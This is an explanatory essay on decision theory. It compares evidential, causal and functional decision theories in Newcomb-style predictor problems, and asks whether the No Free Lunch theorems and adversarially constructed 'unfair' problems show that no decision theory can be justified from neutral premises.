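# Justifying a decision theory: No Free Lunch arguments and the regress in predictor problems

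## Newcomb's problem and the rival decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should weight the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, add up the results, and pick the act with the highest total. They disagree about which probability to use. The disagreement rarely changes what anyone should do in everyday decisions, but it matters a great deal when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs by that prediction, as in Newcomb's problem. The long argument over that puzzle has left open the more general question of whether anyone can show that one decision theory is right without assuming something the other side denies.

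### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, which set off what one journal called "Newcombmania" (*Thinking Inside the Boxes*, Slate, 2002).

In Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000 and a second, opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). You know that a reliable predictor has already forecast your choice, and that it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing.

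| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's version of the problem differed slightly from the one now in use. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that he made both boxes opaque and gave the reader "enormous confidence" in the predictor without stating a percentage. Later writers made the $1,000 visible and put a number on the confidence, but these changes don't affect the structure of the problem.

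In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) spells out some conditions that usually go unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and does not see the future. You have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, so this thinking cannot influence the forecast. You play once, you care only about the money, and you value each extra dollar equally.

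Neal defines the predictor's accuracy as the probability R that the forecast is right given the act, with the same R for people who take one box and people who take two. Overall accuracy is not a suitable measure because it can be high even when the predictor has no skill. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts two-boxing is right 99% of the time, but every one-boxer finds an empty box. Neal's definition rules this predictor out, and Neal thinks it also resolves the complaint that the problem is too loosely specified to have an answer.

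### Evidential and causal decision theory

One act *dominates* another if it does better in every state of the world. In the table above, two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more in each column. But dominance reasoning can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so she should not study. Her reasoning is mistaken because studying changes how likely she is to pass.

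The standard fix is *expected utility*, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. That "if" causes a problem because it has two natural readings.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as conditional probability. Where A is an act and S ranges over the states of the world:

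EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

The weight on each state is the probability the agent would give it on learning that they had done A. The agent then picks the act with the highest total, which is the act that would be the best news.

Causal decision theory (CDT) has several formulations. David Lewis's version of 1981 is the easiest to apply here:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The probability of K is not conditioned on A, because the agent's act does not affect which K is true. In Newcomb's problem, the two relevant hypotheses are that the million is in the box whatever the agent does and that the box is empty whatever the agent does.

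Now take a predictor with 99% accuracy, and let utility equal dollars. By EDT's formula:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000. For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the million is already in the opaque box. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

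EDT's answer depends only weakly on the predictor's accuracy, R. The expected value of one-boxing is $1,000,000 × R, and that of two-boxing is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × R. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing when R is greater than 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

| Accuracy | One-boxing by EDT | Two-boxing by EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
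| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |

EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Because the million is a thousand times the smaller prize, EDT favours one-boxing whenever it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001. This low threshold bears on the objection that Newcomb's problem is science fiction. Neal argues that a predictor good enough to make EDT and CDT disagree could work with present technology, by using statistical patterns in who chooses what.

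The two sides can't simply check which formula is correct, as Schmidtz and Wright show by relabelling the columns of the payoff table. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. Nothing about the boxes has changed, so the dominance argument works only with a rule for which states can be used as columns.

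Everyone accepts that the states should be independent of the acts, which is the rule the exam student broke. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz traces the whole split between the two camps to what kind of independence this rule requires. If the states must be *causally* independent of the acts, the predictor's forecast can serve as a state, dominance applies, and you take both boxes. If they must be *probabilistically* independent, the forecast can't serve as a state, because your act is strong evidence about it. Each camp accuses the other of repeating the student's mistake.

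Both camps have informal arguments as well as formulas. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took two left with a thousand. Two-boxers ask you to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants you to be as rich as possible. She will tell you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. Schwarz observes that since you already know her advice, you can follow it even if she does not exist. The argument is good, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that advice conditional on the box's contents is the wrong kind to want.

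### Logical decision theories

A newer family of theories has a different account of what an agent chooses. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) proposed that an agent should regard its decision as the output of a computation that may also occur elsewhere, for instance in a predictor's model of the agent. The Alignment Forum's page *Newcomb's Problem* states the rule as deciding "as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm". Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, is a later member of the family. These theories recommend one-boxing in the ordinary problem, as EDT does, but a variant in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million distinguishes them from EDT. A follower of CDT takes both boxes. So does a follower of EDT, because once the agent has seen the money, its choice is no longer evidence about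 whether the money is there, and $1,001,000 beats $1,000,000. A follower of functional decision theory takes only the box containing the million. Schwarz explains the reasoning in a critical essay, *On Functional Decision Theory*. The agent asks what would be the case if the theory's output in this problem were two-boxing, and in that case the predictor would probably have foreseen it and put in nothing.

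Schwarz thinks this is absurd, since the million is in plain view. He also objects that the theory's output is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing something mathematically impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for working out what would follow. They call this the main open question for their theory.

EDT also has an odd consequence, which is that its followers will sometimes pay a large sum to avoid free information. In one of Schwarz's exercises, the predictor in the ordinary problem threatens to show you what is in the opaque box unless you pay 100,000, and the reader has to explain why a follower of EDT pays. If the amounts are in dollars and the predictor is 99% accurate, refusing to pay is worth about $11,000, because you will take both boxes whatever you see, and the predictor has very probably foreseen that. If you pay, you don't see the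 contents and you take only the opaque box, which is worth $990,000 less the fee, or $890,000.

### What philosophers think

Nozick reported in 1969 that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly over which answer it was. The 2020 PhilPapers survey, the latest large survey of professional philosophers, also found them divided, though many more took neither side. Of the 1,071 people who answered the Newcomb question, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.81% gave another answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. (The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse several answers.) Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) contains the full analysis of the survey.

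Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. According to a forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. People who study the arguments closely may come to see that the causal ones are better, or the field may train its students in causal theories or attract people who already have causal intuitions. The survey cannot separate these explanations. It also asked about an act and not a theory, so a vote for one box could come from a follower of EDT, a follower of a logical decision theory, or someone with no theory at all. Neal, who argues for two boxes in the ordinary problem, concedes at the start of his 2026 paper that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus.

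### What it would take to be privileged

A decision theory is *privileged*, as the term is used here, if one is entitled to use it without first granting an assumption that its rivals reject. CDT might be the correct theory of rational choice without being privileged, since there might be no argument for it that a committed one-boxer must accept. The arguments so far don't show that either CDT or EDT is privileged, because the dominance argument assumes that causal independence is the kind that matters, and EDT's calculation assumes that it is not. Schwarz writes of a parallel dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, over whether to pay a blackmailer: "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

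Performance is the obvious candidate for a source of neutral premises, since one-boxers do leave richer, but comparing performance requires specifying which problems count and how to measure success. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance, and proposes judging a decision theory by how a whole population would fare if the theory were enforced on it. A two-boxer may well ask why that should be the test of a single person's choice.

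Axioms look more promising because they don't refer to boxes. A *representation theorem* shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain constraints, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then those preferences match expected utility under some assignment of probabilities and utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists one such theorem for EDT, by Richard Jeffrey, one for CDT, by Brad Armendt, and a very general one, by James Joyce, which yields either theory depending on how one interprets its probabilities. Joyce's theorem alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one theory over the other.

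People also judge decision theories by their intuitions about cases. Yudkowsky describes a gene that makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum itself lowers the risk. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of non-chewers; among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Yet chewers as a group die this way far more often than non-chewers, because people with the gene tend to chew. Chewing is therefore evidence that someone has the gene, but it lowers their risk whether or not they have it. Most people would chew, which counts against EDT, at least on a simple application of its formula. But many of the same people would take one box in Newcomb's problem, which counts against CDT.

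The last candidate is self-endorsement. Perhaps a theory is justified if an agent who follows it would choose to keep it when free to switch to any other. Yudkowsky argues that followers of CDT and EDT fail this test on a large class of problems, because they would choose to rewrite themselves to imitate his theory. Causal decision theorists can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box and still irrational to take one box.

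Self-endorsement also makes it easy to see a *regress*, a chain in which each answer requires a further answer of the same kind. If an agent should adopt whichever theory it would be best to adopt, we need a standard for "best", and CDT and EDT supply different ones. Choosing between those standards requires another standard, and so on. This regress is about which theory to use, and it can arise without a predictor.

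A different regress concerns what the predictor has foreseen. Suppose a predictor hides a prize in whichever of two boxes it expects you to leave, and you may take only one. If you are inclined to take the left box, the prize is probably in the right one, so you should switch. But the predictor may have foreseen the switch, in which case the prize is in the left one. This regress does not arise in Newcomb's problem for a follower of CDT, who gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes whatever the forecast was. Where it does arise, it can trouble even an agent who is certain which decision theory is correct. A *fixed point*, a forecast that remains correct once the agent has taken it into account, might stop the regress. An agent who found one would know what to expect of the predictor, but this would not help settle the dispute between CDT and EDT.

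## What the No Free Lunch theorems prove

To compare decision theories by how well they perform, you have to decide which problems to count, and each side can pick problems that suit it. Counting every possible problem equally seems neutral. In the 1990s David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist who later also wrote about Newcomb's problem, showed that all learning algorithms perform equally well when compared this way. This result and related ones are called the No Free Lunch theorems. They are about learning from examples and searching for good solutions, though some people have since used them to argue against decision theories.

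### Learning from examples

A learning algorithm takes correctly labeled examples and predicts the labels of cases it has not seen. Suppose there are three inputs, a, b and c, each labeled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labelings. The learner is given the labels of a and b and must predict the label of c. The table compares three learners. The first predicts the same label as b, the second predicts the opposite of b's label, and the third always predicts 1.

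| Labels seen (a, b) | Labelings still possible | Copier is right on | Contrarian is right on | "Always 1" is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 | 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 | 111 |

In every row, two labelings fit the data and they disagree about c, so any prediction is right for exactly one of them. A learner is a choice of 0 or 1 for each of the four rows, so there are sixteen possible learners, and each is right for four of the eight labelings.

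Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved this for any finite set of inputs and labels. Let f be the target, meaning the true assignment of labels, let m be the number of examples the learner has had, and let C be its error. Then

Σ P(C | f, m), summed over every possible f, is the same for all learning algorithms.

Each term is the probability that the learner has error C if f is the true function. The sum weights every f equally. Since the equation holds for each value of C, the algorithms have the same distribution of errors as well as the same average.

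The theorem requires that C count only errors on cases outside the training set, which Wolpert calls *off-training-set error*. If we scored all three inputs in the example, a learner that repeated the labels it had seen for a and b would average 2.5 right out of 3, and one that contradicted them would average 0.5. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) defends the restriction as a way to separate memory from generalisation, and says that neither measure of error is the "right" one. The theorem also requires that the true labels of the unseen cases not influence the examples the learner gets.

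The theorem also depends on how mistakes are scored. It holds if every wrong answer counts equally. Suppose instead that a learner may predict any number between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the square of the prediction's distance from the truth. Always predicting 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 every time, while committing to 0 or 1 gives a penalty of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. Hedging then does better than committing when averaged over all labelings, without any assumption about which labelings are likely. Wolpert's companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), covers the differences that do exist between algorithms.

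In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2019) proves a version for methods that predict either 0 or 1 as the next item in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such method and any pattern of hits and misses, such as hit, miss, hit, exactly one sequence produces that pattern. We can construct it by running the method and making each item match the prediction where the pattern has a hit and differ from it where the pattern has a miss. Every method therefore pairs the possible sequences one-to-one with the possible patterns. Of the 1,024 sequences of length ten, for example, every method gets all ten items right on exactly one and five items right on exactly 252.

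### Searching for a good solution

The 1997 theorem of Wolpert and William Macready is about search algorithms, which check points one at a time to find one with a high value. They can use the values found so far to choose the next point. All search algorithms perform equally well on average over all functions from a finite set of points to a finite set of values.

The eight labelings also illustrate this. If the labels are treated as values and you are searching for a 1, you first find one at the first check in four of the eight functions, at the second in two, and at the third in one. This holds whatever order you check the points in, even if you use earlier values to choose the next point. The remaining function has no 1 to find.

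This assumes that you never check the same point twice. Somebody who kept rechecking point a would find a 1 in only four of the eight functions, while a searcher who never repeated a point would find a 1 in seven of them. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, notes that the assumption corresponds to off-training-set error in learning. *Social Algorithms* (2018), a review of optimisation methods, points out that algorithms used in practice may not strictly meet this condition, which leaves some room for free lunches.

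### Priors and adversaries

A *prior* is a probability distribution over the possible targets, held before any data come in. The theorems seem to depend on a uniform prior, and an obvious objection is that nobody believes all labelings are equally likely. Wolpert answers that there are, loosely speaking, "as many priors" for which algorithm A beats algorithm B as there are for which B beats A.

The small example shows why. Any prior over the eight labelings has a mirror image, made by swapping the probabilities of each two labelings that differ only at c. A learner that is right about c with probability 0.8 under the first prior is right with probability 0.2 under the mirror image. So if A beats B under the first prior, B beats A by the same margin under the mirror image. You therefore need to say something about what the real prior is, not just that it isn't uniform.

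Wolpert applies this to *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. You hold back part of the data, see which algorithm predicts that part best, and use that one. Anti-cross-validation picks the algorithm that predicts the held-back data worst. Wolpert counts as many priors that favour anti-cross-validation as favour cross-validation.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reply that anyone who doubts that all labelings deserve equal weight can also doubt that all priors do. They seem to be right. If you average all the priors over the eight labelings evenly, you get the uniform prior back, so the theorem about averages over priors relies on the same symmetry as the original.

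Joseph Culberson's 1998 formulation uses no priors. An adversary makes up the answers as the search proceeds, without fixing a function in advance. It only has to stay consistent with its earlier answers, and any answer does, because the searcher never asks about the same point twice. With three points and two values, there are eight possible strings of answers, and the adversary can give any of them whatever the searcher asks and in whatever order, so no search method gets an easier list. The Bactra Review's *Truth from Trash* calls the adversary version "equivalent if not stronger" than the one with a prior.

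The adversary can also answer 0 every time, so that the searcher never finds a 1. This is allowed because some function has those values. Against a learner, the adversary can wait for each prediction and declare the opposite. Critics of decision theories use a similar construction when they design a problem to defeat a particular theory. The adversary argument concerns the worst case and requires no assumption about how probable that case is. But it also proves less, because an adversary could defeat every algorithm even if some algorithms were better than others in a world without one.

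### Where the theorems stop

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. A set is closed under permutation if, for every function in it, the set also contains every function made by shuffling that function's values among the points.

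Suppose you know that the values never decrease from a to b to c. The possible functions are 000, 001, 011 and 111. This set isn't closed, because shuffling 001 gives 010, which is missing. A searcher looking for a 1 should start at c, where three of the four functions have a 1, rather than at a, where only one does. Closed sets are also rare. In the three-point example, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed, and Igel and Toussaint report that in general the number of closed sets is negligible compared with the number of all sets. They add that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed.

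The theorems also assume a finite, or at least discrete, set of points. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorems hold for functions on the real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

Even where the theorems hold, two algorithms with the same average can differ when you compare them problem by problem. Suppose that out of 100 problems, A beats B by 45 points on ten and B beats A by 5 points on the other ninety. Their averages are equal, but A is never more than 5 points behind B, while B is sometimes 45 points behind A. Wolpert calls such differences *head-to-head minimax distinctions* and accepts them as one kind of free lunch.

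In 2005 Wolpert and Macready found another kind of free lunch, in self-play, where practice games produce a champion that then has to face an opponent. A toy version shows how this differs from ordinary search. Suppose you have two moves and your opponent has two replies. Each of the four combinations is a win or a loss for you, so there are sixteen possible games. You may look up one combination before you choose your move, and you succeed only if your move wins against both replies. One rule is to look up your first move against the first reply, then choose that move if it wins and the other move if it loses. This rule succeeds in six of the sixteen games. The reverse rule, which chooses the other move after a win and the first move after a loss, succeeds in two. The first rule does better over all sixteen games because a move's success depends partly on the result you have already seen.

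Finally, free lunches are available to anyone who commits to a suitable prior. One such prior spreads probability evenly over the possible *proportions* of 1s in a long sequence rather than over the sequences themselves. This yields Laplace's rule, by which the next item is a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n trials. After ten 1s in a row, that probability is 11/12, whereas it is still 1/2 under the uniform prior over sequences.

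Ray Solomonoff proposed a more general prior in 1964. It gives a sequence s a probability roughly proportional to 2 to the power of −K(s), where K(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s. A very short program can print a million 1s, but the shortest program for a typical run of a million coin tosses is about as long as the run itself, so the regular sequence gets vastly more probability. A learner that expects simple patterns to continue will do well on average under this prior, but that doesn't settle whether one may assume it. Schurz thinks there is no objective answer to which prior is more natural, since "uniform" means different things depending on whether you count sequences or proportions.

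### The dispute over induction

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we cannot justify induction, the practice of projecting past patterns into the future. We can suppose without contradiction that induction will fail from now on, and defending it by citing its past success itself relies on induction. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* presents Wolpert's theorem as a more rigorous form of Hume's point. Schurz, Wolpert, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree about how much of our inductive practice can still be justified given the theorem.

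Schurz thinks the uniform prior is a very strange thing to believe. Under it, the next item is a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, whatever has happened so far. Someone who holds this prior is certain in advance that the world is a series of fair coin tosses. No method of prediction can beat guessing in such a world, so it is hardly surprising that all methods tie there.

But Schurz argues that one form of induction is the best anyone can do, not that induction is reliable in the actual world. His method, *meta-induction*, averages the predictions of the other available methods, weighted by how well each method has done so far. (Simply copying the current leader won't always work, because in some sequences each leader fails as soon as you start to follow it.) Schurz reports a proof that in the long run meta-induction does at least as well as the best method available to you, in every possible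 world, even if one of the methods is a genuine clairvoyant. He then argues that because ordinary induction has so far been the most successful method we have, meta-induction justifies continuing to use it. Schurz holds that this isn't circular, because the case for meta-induction doesn't depend on induction's track record.

Meta-induction's free lunch does not contradict the theorems, because the uniform prior gives zero total probability to the infinite sequences on which it occurs.

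Wolpert replies that the theorems apply to meta-induction like any other method. Its chance of predicting the next item correctly, averaged over all targets, is one half. Its advantage lies in head-to-head comparisons with other methods, and he says this is no reason to prefer a method on the usual Bayesian account of decision. He adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and rarely switch between them, so a guarantee for someone who updates after every observation gives them little support. He also thinks Schurz has misread him. He says the uniform prior is a mathematical tool, and that he never treated it as a fair picture of the world or of our ignorance.

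He also disputes the claim that meta-induction must succeed if anything does. Suppose cross-validation chooses between a learner that predicts whichever label has been more common and one that predicts the rarer label. The two learners always disagree, so cross-validation and anti-cross-validation do too, and the error rates of these two methods add up to 1. If all labels are the same, cross-validation is always right. By the theorem, some other prior must offset this success, and under that prior cross-validation does worse than guessing and anti-cross-validation does better.

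I use "must" here in Schurz's sense of a long-run guarantee relative to a pool of methods. Wolpert's counterexample is about expected success on unseen cases under a chosen prior, so the guarantee and the counterexample can both be correct. Wolpert more or less concedes this when he says that whether a method has such a guarantee depends on how you compare methods. Neither proof shows which comparison ought to guide us.

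Sterkenburg and Grünwald object instead to where Wolpert put the burden of proof. In 1996 he said that users of an algorithm had to show that the true prior favoured it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must first justify his uniform weighting, and hasn't. They think a weaker claim survives without it, namely that for any algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. So there is no universal learner, but it doesn't follow that all learners are equally good.

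They then argue that many standard methods take in more than data. The user also supplies a model, such as a list of candidate rules, and the method picks the rule that made the fewest errors on the examples. If the list has N rules and there are n independent examples drawn from the same source, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

√(ln N / 2n).

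With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 1.9 percentage points. The bound holds for any source. A method that picks the rule with the *most* errors comes equally close to the worst rule on the list, so the first method is better relative to the model.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how this is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, by which the two methods tie. Under the uniform prior, the best and worst rules on the list both predict about as well as a coin toss. The method still finds nearly the best rule, but that rule has almost no advantage over the others. The bound counts errors on all cases and the theorem counts only those on unseen ones, but this difference is often too small to reconcile the two results. If each case has 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely, and there are fewer than a million examples, the two measures of error differ on average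 by less than about one in a million.

Their defence doesn't apply to every method. They note that in deep learning the model is so flexible that it rules out almost nothing, and the training procedure seems to steer towards simple solutions, so one can't cleanly separate the method from its assumptions.

This kind of justification also leaves Hume's problem of induction unsolved. It gives someone who rejects your list of rules no reason to trust the rule you pick from it, so the method is not privileged in the sense defined earlier. If you defend the list with earlier evidence, you rely on a further inference that has its own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this could lead to an endless regress, but they think the regress soon stops being about machine learning and becomes the ordinary problem of induction, which the theorems neither solve nor worsen.

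## Problems built to defeat a given decision procedure

Two-boxers often complain that Newcomb's problem was designed to leave followers of CDT poor, and that someone could design a similar problem for any other theory. On this view, the one-boxer's million reflects the design of the problem and is weak evidence of which theory is correct. People support the complaint with No Free Lunch reasoning, which suggests that whatever a decision theory gains on some problems it loses on others. One version of the complaint is provable, but it is much weaker than the No Free Lunch theorems.

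### A trick for every procedure

The blog page *Poor one-boxers* describes a problem built to defeat EDT. In an endless line of copies of you, each copy cares only about its own money and faces a small Newcomb problem, with $10 in the visible box and either $100 or nothing in the opaque one. Before choosing, each copy receives $1,000 if the copy just before it in the line takes both boxes, or $100 if that copy takes one. One-boxers all have one-boxers in front of them, so they leave with $100 or $200, while two-boxers leave with $1,010 or $1,110.

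Noticing this pattern doesn't help a follower of EDT who has already counted the first payment. Their choice is no longer evidence about the size of that payment, so they consider only the boxes and take one.

A general recipe can produce such a problem for any decision procedure that a computer can run, provided the procedure always reaches an answer. The problem offers several options. Before the agent arrives, a predictor runs the procedure on this same problem, sees which option it picks, and sets a lower payoff for that option than for the others. An agent that follows the procedure then picks the option with the lowest payoff.

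If you patch the procedure by adding an exception for this problem, the patched procedure is a new program, and the same recipe gives a new problem that defeats it. Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a forum post about timeless decision theory (TDT), compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent, computable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unprovable, and if you add that sentence as an axiom, the larger set leaves another true sentence unprovable.

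One forum example uses ten numbered boxes, of which you may open one. The predictor has run a deterministic algorithm, A, on this problem, left the box A picks empty, and put $100 in each of the other nine. A's code is public. If A picks box four, anyone who chooses by A gets nothing, while anyone else can run A, learn that box four is empty, and collect $100 from another box. Even a rule that picks the alphabetically first label collects $100, from box eight.

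Now suppose the predictor runs the agent's own procedure, and the procedure may use a random device that the predictor cannot foresee. The predictor leaves empty the box that the agent is most likely to take. The agent's average winnings are then

$100 × (1 − probability of its likeliest box).

The agent's expected payoff is greatest when it is equally likely to choose any of the ten boxes, which gives $90. An outsider who knows how the predictor breaks ties still gets $100. If the predictor can also foresee the outcome of the random device, the agent gets nothing. People who write such problems often stipulate that the predictor can do this.

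### How the recipe differs from the theorems

For each procedure, the recipe produces a problem on which that procedure does badly, but it leaves open how the procedure does on everything else. It therefore doesn't show that a procedure's good results on some problems are offset by bad results on the others, which is how Smith (2009), in *A No Free Lunch Result for Optimization and Its Implications*, summarises the search theorems. Suppose there are 1,000 problems that each pay $100 for the right choice, and procedure A fails only on its own ten-box problem. Procedure A collects $99,900, while a rule that takes the alphabetically first option might fail on most of the 1,000.

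The other difference is what the agent knows. Learners tie on average because they have to guess labels they have not seen, and the tie disappears if a learner already knows the true labels. A decision theory starts from a description of the problem that includes the payoffs. Suppose one box holds $1, another holds $2, and you know which is which. Taking the larger prize gets you $2 in either arrangement of the boxes, while always taking the left box averages $1.50 over the two.

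A *reversed* Newcomb predictor illustrates the importance of this knowledge. It puts the million in the opaque box if it foresees two-boxing, and leaves the box empty if it foresees one-boxing. If it is always right, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with nothing. Let p be the probability that you meet an ordinary predictor that is always right, and 1 − p the probability that you meet a reversed one. Two fixed policies then have these average payoffs:

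- Always one-box: $1,000,000 × p
- Always two-box: $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × p

| Chance of the ordinary predictor | Always one-box | Always two-box | EDT, knowing which predictor it faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $1,000,100 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000,500 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $901,000 | $1,000,900 |

The ranking of the fixed policies reverses at p = 0.5005, so which is better depends on which predictors are common, much as the better learning algorithm depends on the prior. But a follower of EDT can switch between the policies, taking one box from the ordinary predictor and both from the reversed one, and it does well each time. A follower of CDT takes both boxes in both cases, so it earns what the fixed two-boxing policy earns.

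The reversed predictor therefore doesn't offset EDT's success in Newcomb's problem. A critic of EDT needs a problem on which EDT does badly even though the agent knows the rules, such as the line of copies. If the agent can't tell which predictor it faces, EDT can do no better than the fixed policy that suits the agent's estimate of p.

### Are these problems fair?

The usual defence is that a decision theory only has to do well on fair problems. Yudkowsky defines a fair problem as one whose outcome depends on what you do and what others predict you will do, but not on what kind of agent you are. The forum question *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* contrasts Newcomb's problem with one that rewards only agents who choose alphabetically. The alphabetical problem is unfair because two agents who make the same choice can receive different amounts. Newcomb's predictor may study how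 the agent thinks, but its forecast depends only on the resulting decision. The post expresses doubt that this defence covers Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the predictor can foresee only sufficiently simple agents.

*Problematic Problems for TDT* gives an example of a plainly unfair problem. Whatever the agent takes, the opaque box is empty if the predictor detects that the agent runs TDT, and holds a million otherwise. Agents that run TDT do badly here, but not because of anything they choose.

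The definition doesn't seem to exclude the ten-box problem, though. Any agent who opens box four gets nothing, however they chose it, and any agent who opens another box gets $100. A does badly only because it picks box four.

*Problematic Problems for TDT* describes two more problems of this sort. In the simpler one, the predictor announces that it has already simulated a follower of TDT facing the same problem, and that it put the million in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box. A real follower of TDT treats its own decision and the simulated one as outputs of the same computation, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Everyone else can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed, so they can safely take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If the visible box held nearly a million instead of $1,000, they would get almost twice as much as the follower of TDT.

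In the post's other problem, one of ten boxes contains $1,000,000. The predictor puts the money in the box that a simulated follower of TDT is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered such box if there is a tie. The least likely of ten boxes can't have a probability above 1/10, so a follower of TDT wins at most 10% of the time. It can reach 10% by making all ten equally likely, in which case the money is in box one. Any other agent can work this out and take box one. A commenter points out that the same construction works with any theory in place of TDT.

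Several commenters replied that the agents don't face the same problem, because an agent who follows TDT can't tell whether it is real or simulated, while every other agent knows it is real. One proposal is to tighten the definition so that an agent's initial knowledge can't depend on its decision procedure either. This would exclude the simulation problems and keep Newcomb's problem, but it looks like a definition written to protect a theory from its counterexamples.

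Another proposal is to exploit small differences between programs. For example, Alice and Bob might run programs that are identical except for a comment giving the agent's name. If the predictor says that it simulated Alice, Bob can tell that he is not the simulated agent and take both boxes. But Alice still loses out, and the predictor could have simulated Bob instead. Agents who treat near-copies as strangers may also fail to cooperate with them in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate.

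In a further variant, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a follower of CDT or a follower of TDT, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. Neither theory is singled out. The simulated follower of TDT one-boxes and the simulated follower of CDT two-boxes, so the million is there half the time. A real follower of TDT averages $500,000 and a real follower of CDT averages $501,000. (The comment that describes the case gives $500,500, but the average of $1,000 and $1,001,000 is $501,000.)

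| | The other theory one-boxes | The other theory two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Your theory one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Your theory two-boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

The follower of CDT gets $1,000 more than the follower of TDT, but it would get another $499,000 if its theory recommended one-boxing. The follower of TDT would lose $499,000 if its theory recommended two-boxing. Beating a rival is therefore a poor test of whether a theory has done as well as it could.

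One forum argument tries to show that no theory is best even on fair problems. Suppose some theory were best, and call an agent who follows it B. A "prejudiced Omega" (forum posts often call the predictor Omega) offers agents a choice between $1 and an envelope. The envelope contains $2 for agents who behave like B in a separate test, and $100 for agents who behave differently. The problem seems fair because Omega looks only at behaviour, yet B can get at most $2 while some other agent gets $100. The reply was that a fair problem should depend only on behaviour in the problem at hand, and *Problematic Problems for TDT* includes this condition in its definition of a fair problem.

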